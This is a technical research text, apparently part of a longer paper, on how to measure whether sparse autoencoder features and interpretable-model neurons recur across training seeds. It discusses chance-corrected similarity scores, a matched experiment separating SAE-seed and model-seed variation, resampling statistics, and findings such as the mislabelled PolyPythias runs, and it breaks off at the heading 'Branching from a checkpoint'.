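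Something other than the base models therefore seems to make these decoders alike. McCann trained and evaluated the SAEs on only 65,536 tokens, or 16 per dictionary entry, which gave them little chance to learn the same features from data. Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU SAEs trained on 5 million tokens matched just 28% of a reference SAE's features on the same frozen model. Identical starting weights could explain the similarity if training barely changed the decoders, and so could a fault in the comparison code. Both explanations are conjectures, and McCann's paper does not state how the SAEs were initialised. Counting the matched features that have the same position in both dictionaries would test the first explanation.

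The bracket model is less puzzling because its main runs shared frozen input and output weights, which ties some directions together. The model also has only 64 dimensions, where chance alone gives a best cosine of about 0.4, so a cut-off at 0.5 excludes very little.

McCann presents cosines above 0.9 as the standard evidence that separately trained models share features, citing Lan and colleagues among others. But Lan and colleagues paired features by their activations, so their results don't depend on raw decoder cosines. Any figure for B that does depend on these cosines is suspect, especially if it is high.

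### Null baselines and chance correction

The meaning of a similarity score depends on the baseline, which is the score unrelated features would get. For decoder cosines, one can calculate this baseline exactly. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives the average best cosine between two random dictionaries, and the results are within 0.03% of simulated values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

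Comparison with a random baseline shows that an SAE's reconstruction loss can converge well before its features agree across seeds. In a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, Liu's SAEs reached their final reconstruction loss by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), when their agreement across seeds was still no better than that of random dictionaries. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* likewise reports SAEs that seemed to have converged while their decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the null. With longer training, decoder agreement rose but agreement between activations lagged, so decoder cosine can overstate stability even on a frozen model.

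Scoring above the null isn't enough either. When Liu restarted dead features during training, a common technique, agreement jumped to a peak of 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts. The measured stability therefore depended on when training stopped.

Liu expresses results as multiples of the random value, which is awkward for comparing models of different widths. On Pythia 410M, agreement was 4.3 to 4.7 times random, which sounds much better than 2.44. But chance is lower in larger spaces. In the 1,024 dimensions of Pythia 410M, a dictionary of 10,000 entries would have a null of about 0.12, so 4.5 times random would be a cosine of only 0.54. A better correction is

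$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

where $s$ is the score and $s_0$ is the null. It is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The arithmetic model gets (0.73 − 0.30)/0.70, or 0.61, and Pythia 410M on the assumed dictionary size gets 0.48, which reverses the order.

The same thing can happen between an SAE and an interpretable architecture. In an invented example, SAEs score 0.50 with a null of 0.30, and interpretable models score 0.45 with a null of 0.10. The corrected scores are 0.29 and 0.39. Publishing $s$ and $s_0$ is also useful because the corrected score becomes very sensitive to small errors when the null is close to 1, as it was for explained variance in McCann's bracket model.

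For activation correlation, the null has to come from an experiment, and there are several candidates:

- **Shift the text.** Move one model's activations along by a few thousand tokens and repeat the matching. Each feature keeps its firing rate, but the two models are now responding to different text. The result is the agreement one gets from having many candidates and a finite sample.
- **Mix the features.** The random mixing in Gurnee and colleagues' excess correlation would work here too. However, mixing turns features that rarely fire into ones that are always active, which lowers the null most for the sparsest features, so it can favour one method over the other.
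- **Leave the model untrained.** Train SAEs on base models with random weights, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' control, and take neurons from an untrained copy of the interpretable model with the same share of zero weights. Even untrained models respond differently to different words, so some of their features will correlate. Subtracting this leaves the agreement that comes from training the model.

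The untrained model is the best choice for the main correction because it provides the same test for both methods. Shifting the text takes almost no extra work and catches mistakes. Whichever null is used must go through the entire procedure, including the matching and any cut-off, with the same number of candidates. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs on neural networks that solve physics equations, is a good example of how to report the results. It gives the matched cosine beside the same score for two random dictionaries, along with the correlation between activations.

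### Comparing what features do

Two features can fire on the same tokens but affect their models' predictions differently. To check a matched pair for this, one can switch off each feature in its own model, record how the next-token probabilities change, and correlate the changes. This requires no alignment between models that share a vocabulary, and it works for neurons as well as SAE features.

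There is some evidence that effects agree less well than activations. Ognev and colleagues trained a single dictionary on four language models of about a billion parameters each. Scores for how clearly a description captured a feature's activations correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores for the feature's effect on the output correlated at only 0.48. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) audits two small SAEs and finds features that match the right direction almost perfectly, with a cosine of about 1.0, but whose removal has no effect. Cosine similarity predicted a feature's effect fairly well in the better SAE (a correlation of 0.86) but less well in the worse one (0.47). Both correlations are based on about 20 features.

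Effects are a poor choice for the main score, though. Measuring them takes far more computing, since every feature needs its own runs of the model, and the features with the largest effects can be unrepresentative. In five of Delisle and Tan's models, the 50 SAE features whose removal did the most damage recurred across SAE seeds at a rate of 5% to 11%, compared with 47% to 63% for the whole dictionary. Each SAE had built the dominant direction out of a different set of features, whose other components cancelled out, and removing one feature did so much damage because it broke the cancellation. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, the top 50 recurred at a rate of 73% to 99.5% in the affected models. A study that weights features by their effect should do the same, or it will mostly measure how SAEs represent one direction.

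Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare the effects of steering. They fit a linear map between two models, use it to transfer a feature's direction from one to the other, steer both models along the corresponding directions, and have a language model rate the similarity of the outputs from 1 to 5. This can reveal similarities in longer pieces of text, but it depends on a fitted map and a judge, and each could affect the two methods' scores differently.

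### Dictionaries trained on both models at once

A crosscoder avoids the need for matching by training one dictionary on both models. Each of its features has one activation and two decoder directions, one per model, and training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors.

Such a dictionary favours shared features, because only a limited number of features can be active at once and a feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the total error more than a feature that helps with only one. When Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on artificial data with known concepts, crosscoders learned the shared concepts before those that only one model had. A crosscoder trained on real models almost never learns a feature that has no direction in one of them. Even among the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama 3.1 8B in a comparison with Qwen3 8B, Llama's direction made up on average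 only 89% of the combined length of the two directions. To counter this bias, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve part of the dictionary for each model, which finds more of the exclusive concepts but also mislabels more shared ones as exclusive.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that a standard crosscoder classified many features as shared although their two decoder directions had a cosine near zero. This result is consistent with the bias but doesn't prove it, because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, so even a truly shared feature would have a raw cosine near zero.

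Some of these methods also make features fire together by design. In Ognev and colleagues' SharedSAE, the models jointly select the active features for each token during half of training. If they also select jointly during evaluation, the correlation between models partly measures that joint selection. Ognev and colleagues therefore also evaluate the models with each selecting features independently. SharedSAE then had higher correlations than a rival method, SPARC, which had been ahead under joint selection.

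Even then, SharedSAE's correlations were 1.8 times as high as those of separate SAEs matched afterwards. This is impressive if the goal is one set of labels for several models, but it doesn't estimate B, because each model's features depended on the other models during training. Interpretable architectures can't be given the same help, because a crosscoder trained on two interpretable models would produce its own features rather than the models' neurons.

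### Which score to use

For the main comparison of B with A, I would not use any score that needs a shared coordinate system.

The best choice is the average correlation between one-to-one matched features on held-out text, corrected with a null from untrained models. It applies to SAE features, neurons and channels without a fitted rotation, and it focuses on individual features. A few hundred matched pairs, drawn at random rather than by importance, are enough to check whether features that fire together also have similar effects.

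Some purposes call for a different score:

- **Steering or editing.** If people will use the features to change a model's behaviour, similarity of effects should be the main score, despite the cost. The same applies if the check on matched pairs shows that activations and effects often disagree.
- **Reusing a trained SAE.** Explained variance after rotation is the relevant figure for someone who wants to move an SAE to a retrained model, provided that it comes with a noise baseline and a figure for the variance outside the dominant direction. It has no counterpart for neurons.
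- **One frozen model.** If the question is only about W, decoder cosine is cheap and valid. To subtract W from B, however, one has to compute both with the same score, so W needs an activation correlation too.
- **Features that split or merge.** One-to-one matching gives little credit when one feature in the first run corresponds to three in the second. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares graphs of how features influence one another, using SAEs with different seeds. One-to-one matching recovered 0.22 of a graph, while writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other run recovered 0.57. Someone who cares about what the features jointly represent should allow such combinations for both methods, with a null that allows them too, since a more flexible match also fits unrelated features better.

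## Varying both seeds: the matched experiment

Comparing B with A requires retraining the base model as well as the SAE. No published study of language models seems to have done this and reported both W and B on the same score. The experiment's uncertainty is easy to underestimate because a handful of models can produce dozens of pairs.

### The procedure

Let $M$ be the number of models in each arm of the experiment and $S$ the number of SAEs on each ordinary model.

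1. Train $M$ ordinary models and $M$ interpretable models on the same text with the same tokeniser. Each model seed should change both the initial weights and the data order.
2. Train $S$ SAEs on each ordinary model. Each SAE seed should change the same two things.
3. Choose layers at the same relative depth in both arms, and set the SAE width so that both arms have about the same number of live features.
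4. Run the same held-out text through every model and record the activations.
5. Match the features of every pair of SAEs and every pair of interpretable models, and average the correlations of the matched features.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on untrained models to get a null for each arm, and correct the scores for chance.
7. Report W, B and A, along with the separate score for each pair of models.

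A new seed often changes less than its user intends. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found in the code for Song and colleagues' study that all the SAEs received the same batches in the same order, because the program set the data seed only once. When the program sets the seed also matters. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of fine-tuning with the differences between repeat runs. Chen, Le and colleagues set the seed before the program adds the new weights that fine-tuning will adjust. Setting it later could have left every run with the same starting weights.

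Gerasimov and colleagues found that the effect of depth on SAE stability differs between models, so comparing the arms at several depths is safer than comparing them at one.

Both arms also need the same definition of a live feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* counts an SAE feature as live if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1. The exact cut-off hardly matters there because the features fall into two well-separated groups. But there is no reason to expect a neuron's input and output weights to point the same way, so a shared definition has to be based on how often a feature fires, such as at least 100 times on the held-out text.

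If the arms still have different numbers of live features, the remedy is to change the SAE width. Randomly deleting features from the larger sets would make a feature look unstable whenever its match was deleted.

### Thirty-six pairs from three models

With $M = S = 3$ there are nine SAEs, which form 36 pairs. Nine pairs share a base model and give W, and the other 27 give B. In general, there are $M \cdot S(S-1)/2$ pairs within models and $S^2 \cdot M(M-1)/2$ across them.

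The 27 SAE pairs provide much less evidence than 27 independent pairs would, because they come from only three base models. Those models form three pairs, and each pair supplies nine of the SAE pairs. The interpretable arm has three pairs in total.

The results below are invented. Their scores are corrected for chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Comparison | Scores | Average |
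|---|---|---|
| SAEs on the same base model (models 1, 2 and 3) | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | W = 0.50 |
| SAEs on different base models (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3) | 0.38, 0.30, 0.22 | B = 0.30 |
| Interpretable models (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3) | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | A = 0.35 |

For the SAE method, the perfect score of 1 splits into three parts. All the base models share 0.30 (B), the model seed accounts for 0.20 (W − B), and the SAE seed accounts for 0.50 (1 − W). The interpretable models lead by 0.05 in the matched comparison, whereas comparing W with A would have favoured the SAEs.

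W and B need to be corrected against the same null. Otherwise, W − B will partly measure the difference between the two corrections. SAEs trained on different untrained models can provide this null for both.

The three parts add up to 1 for any score, but they are strictly shares of variance only if the score is an inner product, as CKA is. For matched correlations, they are still a useful description. With either kind of score, an estimate of W − B from a few models can be negative by chance.

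Sellam and colleagues published an early version of this split in 2021, for predictions instead of features. They fine-tuned each of their 25 retrained BERT models five times per task and counted how often two of the resulting models gave the same answer. On sentence pairs for which a common shortcut gives the wrong answer, models fine-tuned from the same BERT agreed 88.3% of the time, and models from different BERTs agreed 81.9% of the time. Fine-tuning accounts for 11.7 percentage points of disagreement, and retraining BERT accounts for another 6.4, about 35% of the total. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, retraining BERT accounts for only about 5% of the disagreement.

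Agreement between predicted labels is an inner product, so W should be at least as large as B, and it is larger in all ten comparisons. But the base model's share varies so much from task to task that one cannot use W − B from another study to correct a published W.

### Why the pairs are not independent

If base model 1 is unusual, that affects 18 of the 27 pairs, so the 27 scores are not independent. In the invented example, if the nine scores for each pair of models are equal, the usual formula, which assumes independence, gives B a standard error of about 0.013.

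A fairer estimate comes from the jackknife, which leaves out one model at a time and recalculates the score. If $B_{-i}$ is the score without model $i$ and $\bar B$ is the average of these scores, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{M-1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(B_{-i}-\bar B\right)^2}$$

With three models, removing one leaves a single pair, so the three values are 0.22, 0.30 and 0.38. The standard error is 0.09, about seven times the naive figure. The same calculation gives 0.06 for A. Since the two arms are independent, the standard error of A − B is about 0.11, and the interpretable architecture's lead of 0.05 is no evidence that it is more stable.

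These errors shrink with the square root of the number of models. If the spread stayed the same, a lead of 0.15 would be twice its standard error with six or seven models in each arm, but a lead of 0.05 would need nearly 60. Training more SAEs on the same three base models makes each pair's average more precise but adds no pairs of models. Two SAEs per model are enough to estimate W, so most of a limited budget should go to more models.

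### Resampling over model seeds

With more models, one can use the multi-bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues introduced with their BERT models. Each round draws as many model seeds as the study has, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It draws test examples in the same way and recalculates the score. After about a thousand rounds, the spread of the scores shows how uncertain the original score is.

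Their method also covers nested randomness, where each model has several inner runs (fine-tuning runs in their case, SAEs here). In each round, they average over all the inner runs of the models drawn and do not resample those runs.

Sellam and colleagues show that ignoring a source of variation can make a difference look more significant. They compared two ways of using altered text to reduce gender bias in BERT. When they resampled both model seeds and test examples, the difference between the two had a p-value of 0.132, which is inconclusive. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds and 0.053 when they resampled only the examples. A study of features should likewise resample both the models and the held-out texts.

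W and B come from the same base models, so each round should use one draw for both. The interpretable models need a separate draw because the design is unpaired.

They devised the method for scores that belong to single models, so it needs an adjustment for pairs. A round that draws the same model twice would compare it with itself, adding within-model agreement to B and a perfect score to A, so these self-pairs have to be left out. Their proof also covers only scores that are averages over test examples. It doesn't cover a matched correlation, though they expect the method to work more widely.

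The bootstrap does not work with only three models. One round in nine draws the same model three times and leaves no pair to compare, and two thirds of the rounds leave only one pair. For a fixed set of texts, the result of a round can only be one of the three pair scores or their average, so publishing the three scores is more informative.

### How much a few reruns can prove

Chen and colleagues derive a limit on what repeat runs can establish. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, and used fixed SAEs to build a graph of which features are active together. They then measured how much fine-tuning had changed the graph from the original model's, on a scale from 0 (identical graphs) to 1 (no shared connections).

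Five runs of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, moved the graph by 0.057 to 0.061, while runs that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. After 29 steps of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the runs were 0.032 to 0.036 from the original model and 0.030 to 0.033 from each other, so the two ranges overlapped. Someone with a single DPO run could have mistaken ordinary variation between runs for an effect of DPO.

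This design varies the models and keeps the SAEs fixed, the reverse of a typical SAE stability study. It works because fine-tuned copies largely keep the original model's coordinates, unlike models trained from scratch.

The null hypothesis is that the original model differs from the reruns no more than they differ from one another. Chen and colleagues prove that if the original and the $k$ reruns are interchangeable under this hypothesis, finding every rerun further from the original than any two reruns are from each other guarantees a p-value of $1/(k+1)$ at best. This limit does not depend on the size of the effect or the number of pairs, so four reruns can guarantee only 1/5 even though they form six pairs. Chen and colleagues later did 20 reruns of supervised fine-tuning, and all 20 were outside the range, which lowers the guaranteed p-value to 1/21.

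They also give a formula for comparing two training recipes. If the recipes have $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs and their scores do not overlap at all, the p-value is at most

$$\frac{2\,n_1!\,n_2!}{(n_1+n_2)!}$$

One can adapt this to test A against B by pairing off the models so that none appears in two pairs, which makes the scores independent. Eight models in each arm give four scores per arm, and if the two sets of scores do not overlap, the p-value is at most 1/35. With six models in each arm, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/10. Three models give only one independent score per arm, so the test is not possible. The method discards most of the pairs, but it does not require an estimate of the spread of their scores.

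### New or reused SAE seeds

The design is nested if all nine SAEs have different seeds, and crossed if the same three SAE seeds are used for every base model. In a nested design, all 27 pairs of SAEs from different base models count towards B. In a crossed design, nine of those pairs share an SAE seed, so B should come from the other 18.

The crossed design has the advantage of showing whether shared initial weights inflate the score. They do if the nine same-seed pairs agree better than the 18 others.

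Brzozowski and Chung show how large such inflation can be on a frozen model. They examined archetypal SAEs, whose dictionary directions must stay close to weighted averages of fixed reference points. Fel and colleagues proposed this design in 2025 and reported that it made features more stable. But the reference points came from a clustering procedure that gave the same result in every run, so every run started training with the same dictionary.

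When Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs different starting dictionaries, archetypal SAEs on Pythia 160M converged toward each other more slowly than ordinary TopK SAEs. The distance between two archetypal runs fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while ordinary SAEs reached 0.17. A separate test showed that a shared starting dictionary alone was enough to produce the apparent stability. Giving ordinary SAEs the shared dictionary lowered the distance between runs after training from 0.200 to 0.112, below the 0.170 of the full archetypal design. With an image model, the distance fell from 0.433 to 0.068.

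In the matched experiment, a shared initialization should matter less and raise activation correlations only slightly, because the same starting direction corresponds to different things in separately trained models. A clear gap between same-seed and different-seed pairs would suggest that the base models are not independent, perhaps because they share some weights, or that the score depends on coordinates.

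An SAE initialized from clusters of its own model's activations could be an exception. If two base models process the same text, entry 500 might start from the same group of tokens in both SAEs, which could raise even an activation correlation.

The crossed check could also settle the doubt about the pruning study by Borobia and colleagues, who used SAE seed 0 for both the original and the pruned models. They trained three to five SAEs for each condition, so they could compare seed 0 on the original model with seed 1 on a pruned model without training any new SAEs.

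### Two studies that come close

*PhysSAE* already uses the design with $M = S = 3$. For each of twelve physics equations, it trains three small networks with different seeds, and three SAEs on each network. But it reports agreement only between SAEs trained on the same network.

For the six equations with published figures, the matched decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.265 to 0.270, compared with 0.255 for two random dictionaries, so the features hardly recur by this measure. They seem to recur well when compared by their activations, since each feature had a counterpart in the other SAEs with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.86. But that correlation also needs to be compared with what chance would produce. The activity in these layers occupies only about three to five effective dimensions, and each feature has 512 candidates to match, so unrelated features could also correlate strongly.

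Calculating B for *PhysSAE* would require no new training, because the networks for each equation run on the same grid of points. The same SAE seed numbers seem to be used in every network, so B should come only from pairs of SAEs with different seed numbers. The whole study took about three and a half hours on one graphics card, so the method could be tested quickly on networks of this kind before it is applied to language models.

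Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, splits the variance of benchmark scores in a similar way. He trained four variants of one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, with three seeds each, and scored nine saved snapshots from every run. Each benchmark score therefore has 108 values, whose variance comes from the variant, the SAE seed and the snapshot. The table shows three of the 34 scores. Both probing benchmarks test how well a single SAE feature predicts a property of the text.

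| Score | SAE variant | SAE seed | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Probing on 113 datasets | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Probing on 5 datasets | 5% | 71% | 24% |

On the smaller probing benchmark, the choice of seed matters far more than the choice of SAE. Results on the larger benchmark suggest that more test data can reduce seed noise considerably, though that benchmark also fits its probes differently. The snapshot column shows that measuring features at only one point in training adds noise. Averaging over several late snapshots would reduce that noise, though some of the snapshot variance in reconstruction error is real improvement during training.

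Shares calculated this way cannot be negative, so pure noise also produces a positive share for the variant. In Chanin's simulation of pure noise, the variant share exceeded 5% in about 21% of trials and exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand. It exceeded 20% for only seven of the 34 real scores. Studies that report variance shares from three seeds should include the same kind of simulation for their own design. Chanin calls three seeds the minimum for such a split and warns that the individual shares are imprecise.

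His results leave out the model seed, because all the SAEs describe the same frozen model.

### Matching models that differ in ability

Weight-sparse transformers need far more compute than ordinary models to predict text equally well, so the two arms can use equal compute or reach equal loss (prediction error), but not both.

Equal loss is the better basis for the main comparison because a model's ability may affect its stability, as the trend with model size in Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggests. At equal budget, the interpretable architecture could look unstable only because its models are weaker. Someone deciding what to build with a fixed budget may still want the equal-budget comparison, but should report it separately.

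To match the loss, one can make the ordinary models smaller or stop their training early. Using smaller models is better because half-trained models may still be in the phase when seeds diverge, so a low B would be weak evidence about finished models. Matching the loss exactly with a smaller model is hard, but one can train ordinary models at two sizes, one with slightly lower loss than the interpretable models and one with slightly higher loss, and interpolate between their B values.

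The base model predicts less well when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction of its activations. An interpretable model has no such problem because its neurons are part of the model itself. A report should therefore give the base models' loss both with and without the SAE in place. The gap will help show whether the SAEs are stable only because they describe the easy part of the activations.

SAE training also has to be long enough. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that 15% of the features it labelled stable or unstable were stable after 50 million training tokens, and 76% after a billion. Undertrained SAEs could appear less stable across seeds than almost any interpretable architecture.

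The agreement between the ordinary models' own neurons can serve as the dense control for A, at no extra training cost.

### What public models save

Retraining takes a lot of compute even for small models. Each of Sellam and colleagues' 25 BERT runs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Researchers can instead download these models, or the PolyPythias models, and train only the SAEs. PolyPythias is the better fit because its models predict the next token, as weight-sparse transformers do, whereas BERT fills in missing words. The PolyPythias models also come in a range of sizes, so researchers can plot B against loss.

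But this saves money only in the SAE arm, because the interpretable models must still be trained from scratch on the same text as the public models. Gao and colleagues' existing models were trained on Python code, so they would not be a fair match for PolyPythias.

The two arms can have different numbers of models, but adding models to only one arm has a limited benefit. In the invented example, going from three to ten ordinary models would cut the standard error of A − B from 0.11 to about 0.08. Adding more could not bring it below 0.06, because the three interpretable models alone contribute that much.

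### Signs of a faulty run

Several problems are visible in the results if one looks for them:

- **Two runs agree before training.** Independent SAEs should start near the chance level and become more alike. Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training, because a line that stays at zero means the runs were never apart.
- **Matched features have the same position in both runs.** This check works for neurons as well as SAE features. Many such matches between two interpretable models suggest that both started from the same weights.
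- **B is clearly higher than W.** The most likely causes are a shared SAE seed or a model that appears twice under different names.
- **W is still rising at the last snapshot.** The SAEs need more training.
- **One model is in all the low-scoring pairs.** Its training may have failed. Its loss is a better guide than the agreement between its SAEs. In *PhysSAE*, networks that failed to solve two of the equations had SAEs whose features matched with correlations of 0.82 and 0.84, about the same as for the successful networks.
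- **Untrained models score almost as high as trained ones.** The score is then measuring the text or the matching procedure more than anything the models learned.
- **A repeated measurement gives a different answer.** When Chen and colleagues rebuilt a graph on a different type of GPU, it moved by about as much as a change of seed would have moved it. In their archived results, the number of DPO runs outside the range of the reruns rose steadily with more training, from none to two to all four. The pattern disappeared when they built every graph on one type of GPU, and they withdrew the finding. All the activations in a comparison should therefore come from the same type of hardware.

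## Holding more fixed when the interpretable model is retrained

A full restart of an interpretable model changes both its initial weights and its data order, and each run requires training a model from start to finish. Researchers can hold more fixed by using the same data order or initial weights in every run, branching several runs from one partly trained model, or converting one finished model repeatedly. Whatever the runs share can't make them differ, so they will usually agree more than full restarts would and therefore overestimate architecture agreement (A).

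For an inner-product score, the argument that W is at least as large as B also applies here. Runs that share a data order, initial weights or early training have an expected agreement of at least A, provided that the study averages over several orders, sets of weights or starting runs. Such a study can therefore show that the interpretable architecture is no more stable than SAEs, but not that it is more stable. For example, if interpretable models with a shared data order agree less than fully restarted SAEs (B), they would also agree less if they shared nothing. If they agree more than B, the shared order may be the reason.

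### Fixing the data order or the initial weights

Let $i$ be an interpretable model's initial weights and $o$ its data order, and let a unit vector $\varphi(i,o)$ represent its features. For an inner-product score, a perfect agreement of 1 then splits into four parts:

$$1 = A + V_i + V_o + V_{io}$$

$V_i$ measures how much the typical result changes with the initial weights, and $V_o$ measures how much it changes with the data order. $V_{io}$ covers everything that depends on the particular combination of the two, including any GPU rounding effects. The agreement is $A + V_o$ between runs that share a data order but start from different weights, and $A + V_i$ between runs that share initial weights but use different data orders.

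Fixing the order therefore removes only $V_o$, the part of the order's effect that is the same for all starting weights. If every combination of starting weights and order produces a different model, nearly all the disagreement is in $V_{io}$, and fixing only the weights or only the order removes almost none of it.

The image classifiers of Summers and Dinneen seem to be such a case. Agreement between predicted labels is an inner product, so the formula applies to their figures. Pairs of classifiers disagreed on 10.7% of images both when everything varied and when only the initial weights varied, so $V_o$ is about zero. They disagreed on 10.6% when only the data order varied, so $V_i$ is about 0.1 percentage points. The remaining 10.6 points belong to the combination. These figures are rough because each experiment held the other sources at a single setting.

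Fixing the data order or the initial weights doesn't reduce the compute needed for each run, either, because every model still has to be trained in full. It could save compute only if fewer runs were enough.

### An SAE's data order and a language model's

When a researcher reorders an SAE's training data, the base model stays the same, so it produces the same activation for a given token in a given text whether the SAE trains on that text first or last. The new order can change only how the SAE learns to describe those activations. Reordering a language model's training data changes the model itself, and therefore the activations to be described.

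The two changes also differ in how much text they replace. Every PolyPythias seed trains on the same collection of 300 billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on the first 8 billion tokens of that collection. If they had shuffled the whole collection before taking each SAE's 8 billion tokens, each SAE would have seen mostly different text. To vary only the order, one has to choose the SAE's text first and then shuffle it.

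A text's effect on a language model may also depend on when in training it appears. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates how far each training example moves Pythia models towards their final weights. Literary texts contribute relatively more early in training, and science and technology texts more later.

Fixing "the data order" for both methods therefore does not treat them alike. For a fair comparison with B, the ordinary models should share a data order if the interpretable models do, and the SAEs trained on them need an order of their own. Using the shuffled data that van der Wal and colleagues released, someone could train an interpretable model on the exact sequence that an existing Pythia model saw.

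### The mislabelled PolyPythias runs

PolyPythias should be well suited to separating the effects of the two things a model seed controls, data order and initial weights. Van der Wal and colleagues released six extra models with 160 million parameters. Three are labeled as differing from the standard Pythia 160M only in data order, and three only in initial weights.

The three "weight-seed" models are mislabeled. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that they did not use different initial weights, so they are in effect imperfect repeats of Pythia 160M. Their final weights were still about as far from Pythia 160M's as those of the models trained with a new data order, which suggests that fixing both the initial weights and the data order does little to keep two language models' weights close.

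The error affects earlier work. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* reports that its results were highly consistent when only the initial weights varied and somewhat less so when the data order varied, and suggests that order may matter more. It seems almost certain that the paper used the released models. If so, it compared repeated runs with runs with new data orders, and has no evidence about initial weights.

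Tang and colleagues trained two replacements with different initial weights but the original data order. They also retrained Pythia 160M itself in the same software environment, so that they would not mistake an effect of the environment for an effect of the weights. Any study that adds runs to a public suite should do the same.

They used these models to study subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a preference from another through apparently unrelated data. They fine-tuned a "teacher" model to favour an animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" on the numbers and measured how likely it was to name the animal. They fine-tuned control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student was more likely to name the animal than every control, and by how much these students typically exceeded their matched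 controls.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

In these Pythia models, shared initial weights seem to have an effect that lasts through training, while a shared data order makes little difference. The pattern did not hold for OLMo, another family of open models, where Tang and colleagues varied the training text instead of its order. There, 37% of students beat every control when only the initial weights were shared, 48% when only the text was, and 37% when neither was. They designed the test to show whether transfer occurs at all, and the Pythia result for a shared data order with different initial weights rests on only two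 retrained models. Preference transfer also doesn't measure whether features match, because one model could pass a preference to another through a few output probabilities even if their neurons had little in common.

Other evidence also indicates that training does not erase every trace of the seed. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes work showing that language models can retain a fingerprint of their training seed. It also describes work in which initial weights and data order both contributed to variation when BERT was fine-tuned. Neither result gives a value for $V_i$ or $V_o$ for features.

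No published study seems to have matched features across the split PolyPythias runs. One could estimate how much of B's disagreement remains when base models share their initial weights by training SAEs on Pythia 160M and its three data-seed models, which would require no new language models.

### One changed weight is enough

The case for fixing the data order assumes that runs on the same data stay close together. Summers and Dinneen found evidence against this in 2021, when they changed a single weight by the smallest possible amount and the loss changed by about 18 million times as much. They concluded that different sources of randomness have similar effects because any change to the weights, however small, leads to the same divergence between runs.

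In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), Jordan found much the same for long training runs and also proved that some spread in test accuracy is unavoidable. If the combined predictions of many trained networks are calibrated for each class, the individual networks must differ in accuracy on a finite test set, even if they would all do equally well on unlimited data. A spread in accuracy is therefore no evidence that one run learned better features than another. BERT-Large was an exception, with real differences in quality between runs.

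Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured when this sensitivity is greatest. They trained an image classifier up to time $t$, copied it, and added a small perturbation to one copy. Both copies then finished training on identical batches, with all other randomness removed. To compare the final weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$, they measured the loss barrier:

$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\; \ell(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')$$

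Here $\ell$ is the training loss. The barrier is the largest rise in loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights, measured above a weighted average of the losses at the endpoints. If there is no barrier, researchers usually say that the runs reached the same low-loss region.

Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a large barrier. Equally small changes made only 0.5% of the way through training produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the network's initial scale had any effect.

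The runs differed in more than the order of their neurons. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's did not lower the barrier, though a better matching method might have. When the barrier was higher, the networks' internal representations also differed more, as measured by a distance based on CKA.

Some training choices reduced the sensitivity, including a slower increase in the learning rate at the start, larger batches, and wider networks with fewer layers. The Adam optimiser and weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, increased it. None of the combinations tested eliminated it. Gao and colleagues train their weight-sparse transformers with a version of Adam that includes weight decay. Their method may add another source of sensitivity because it keeps only the largest weights after each step, so a tiny change can decide which of two nearly equal weights is kept.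 It is unclear whether this matters in practice, because a weight set to zero can become nonzero again.

So there is little reason to expect a shared data order to keep retrained models in the same low-loss region. These results don't show that features fail to recur, since two runs could end in different regions and both contain a detector for quotation marks. The useful control that takes the least compute is to repeat a run with the same initial weights and data order, so that only ordinary GPU rounding varies. If features agree no better between such repeats than between runs that change both the weights and the order, there is no point in fixing only one of them.

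### Branching from a checkpoint

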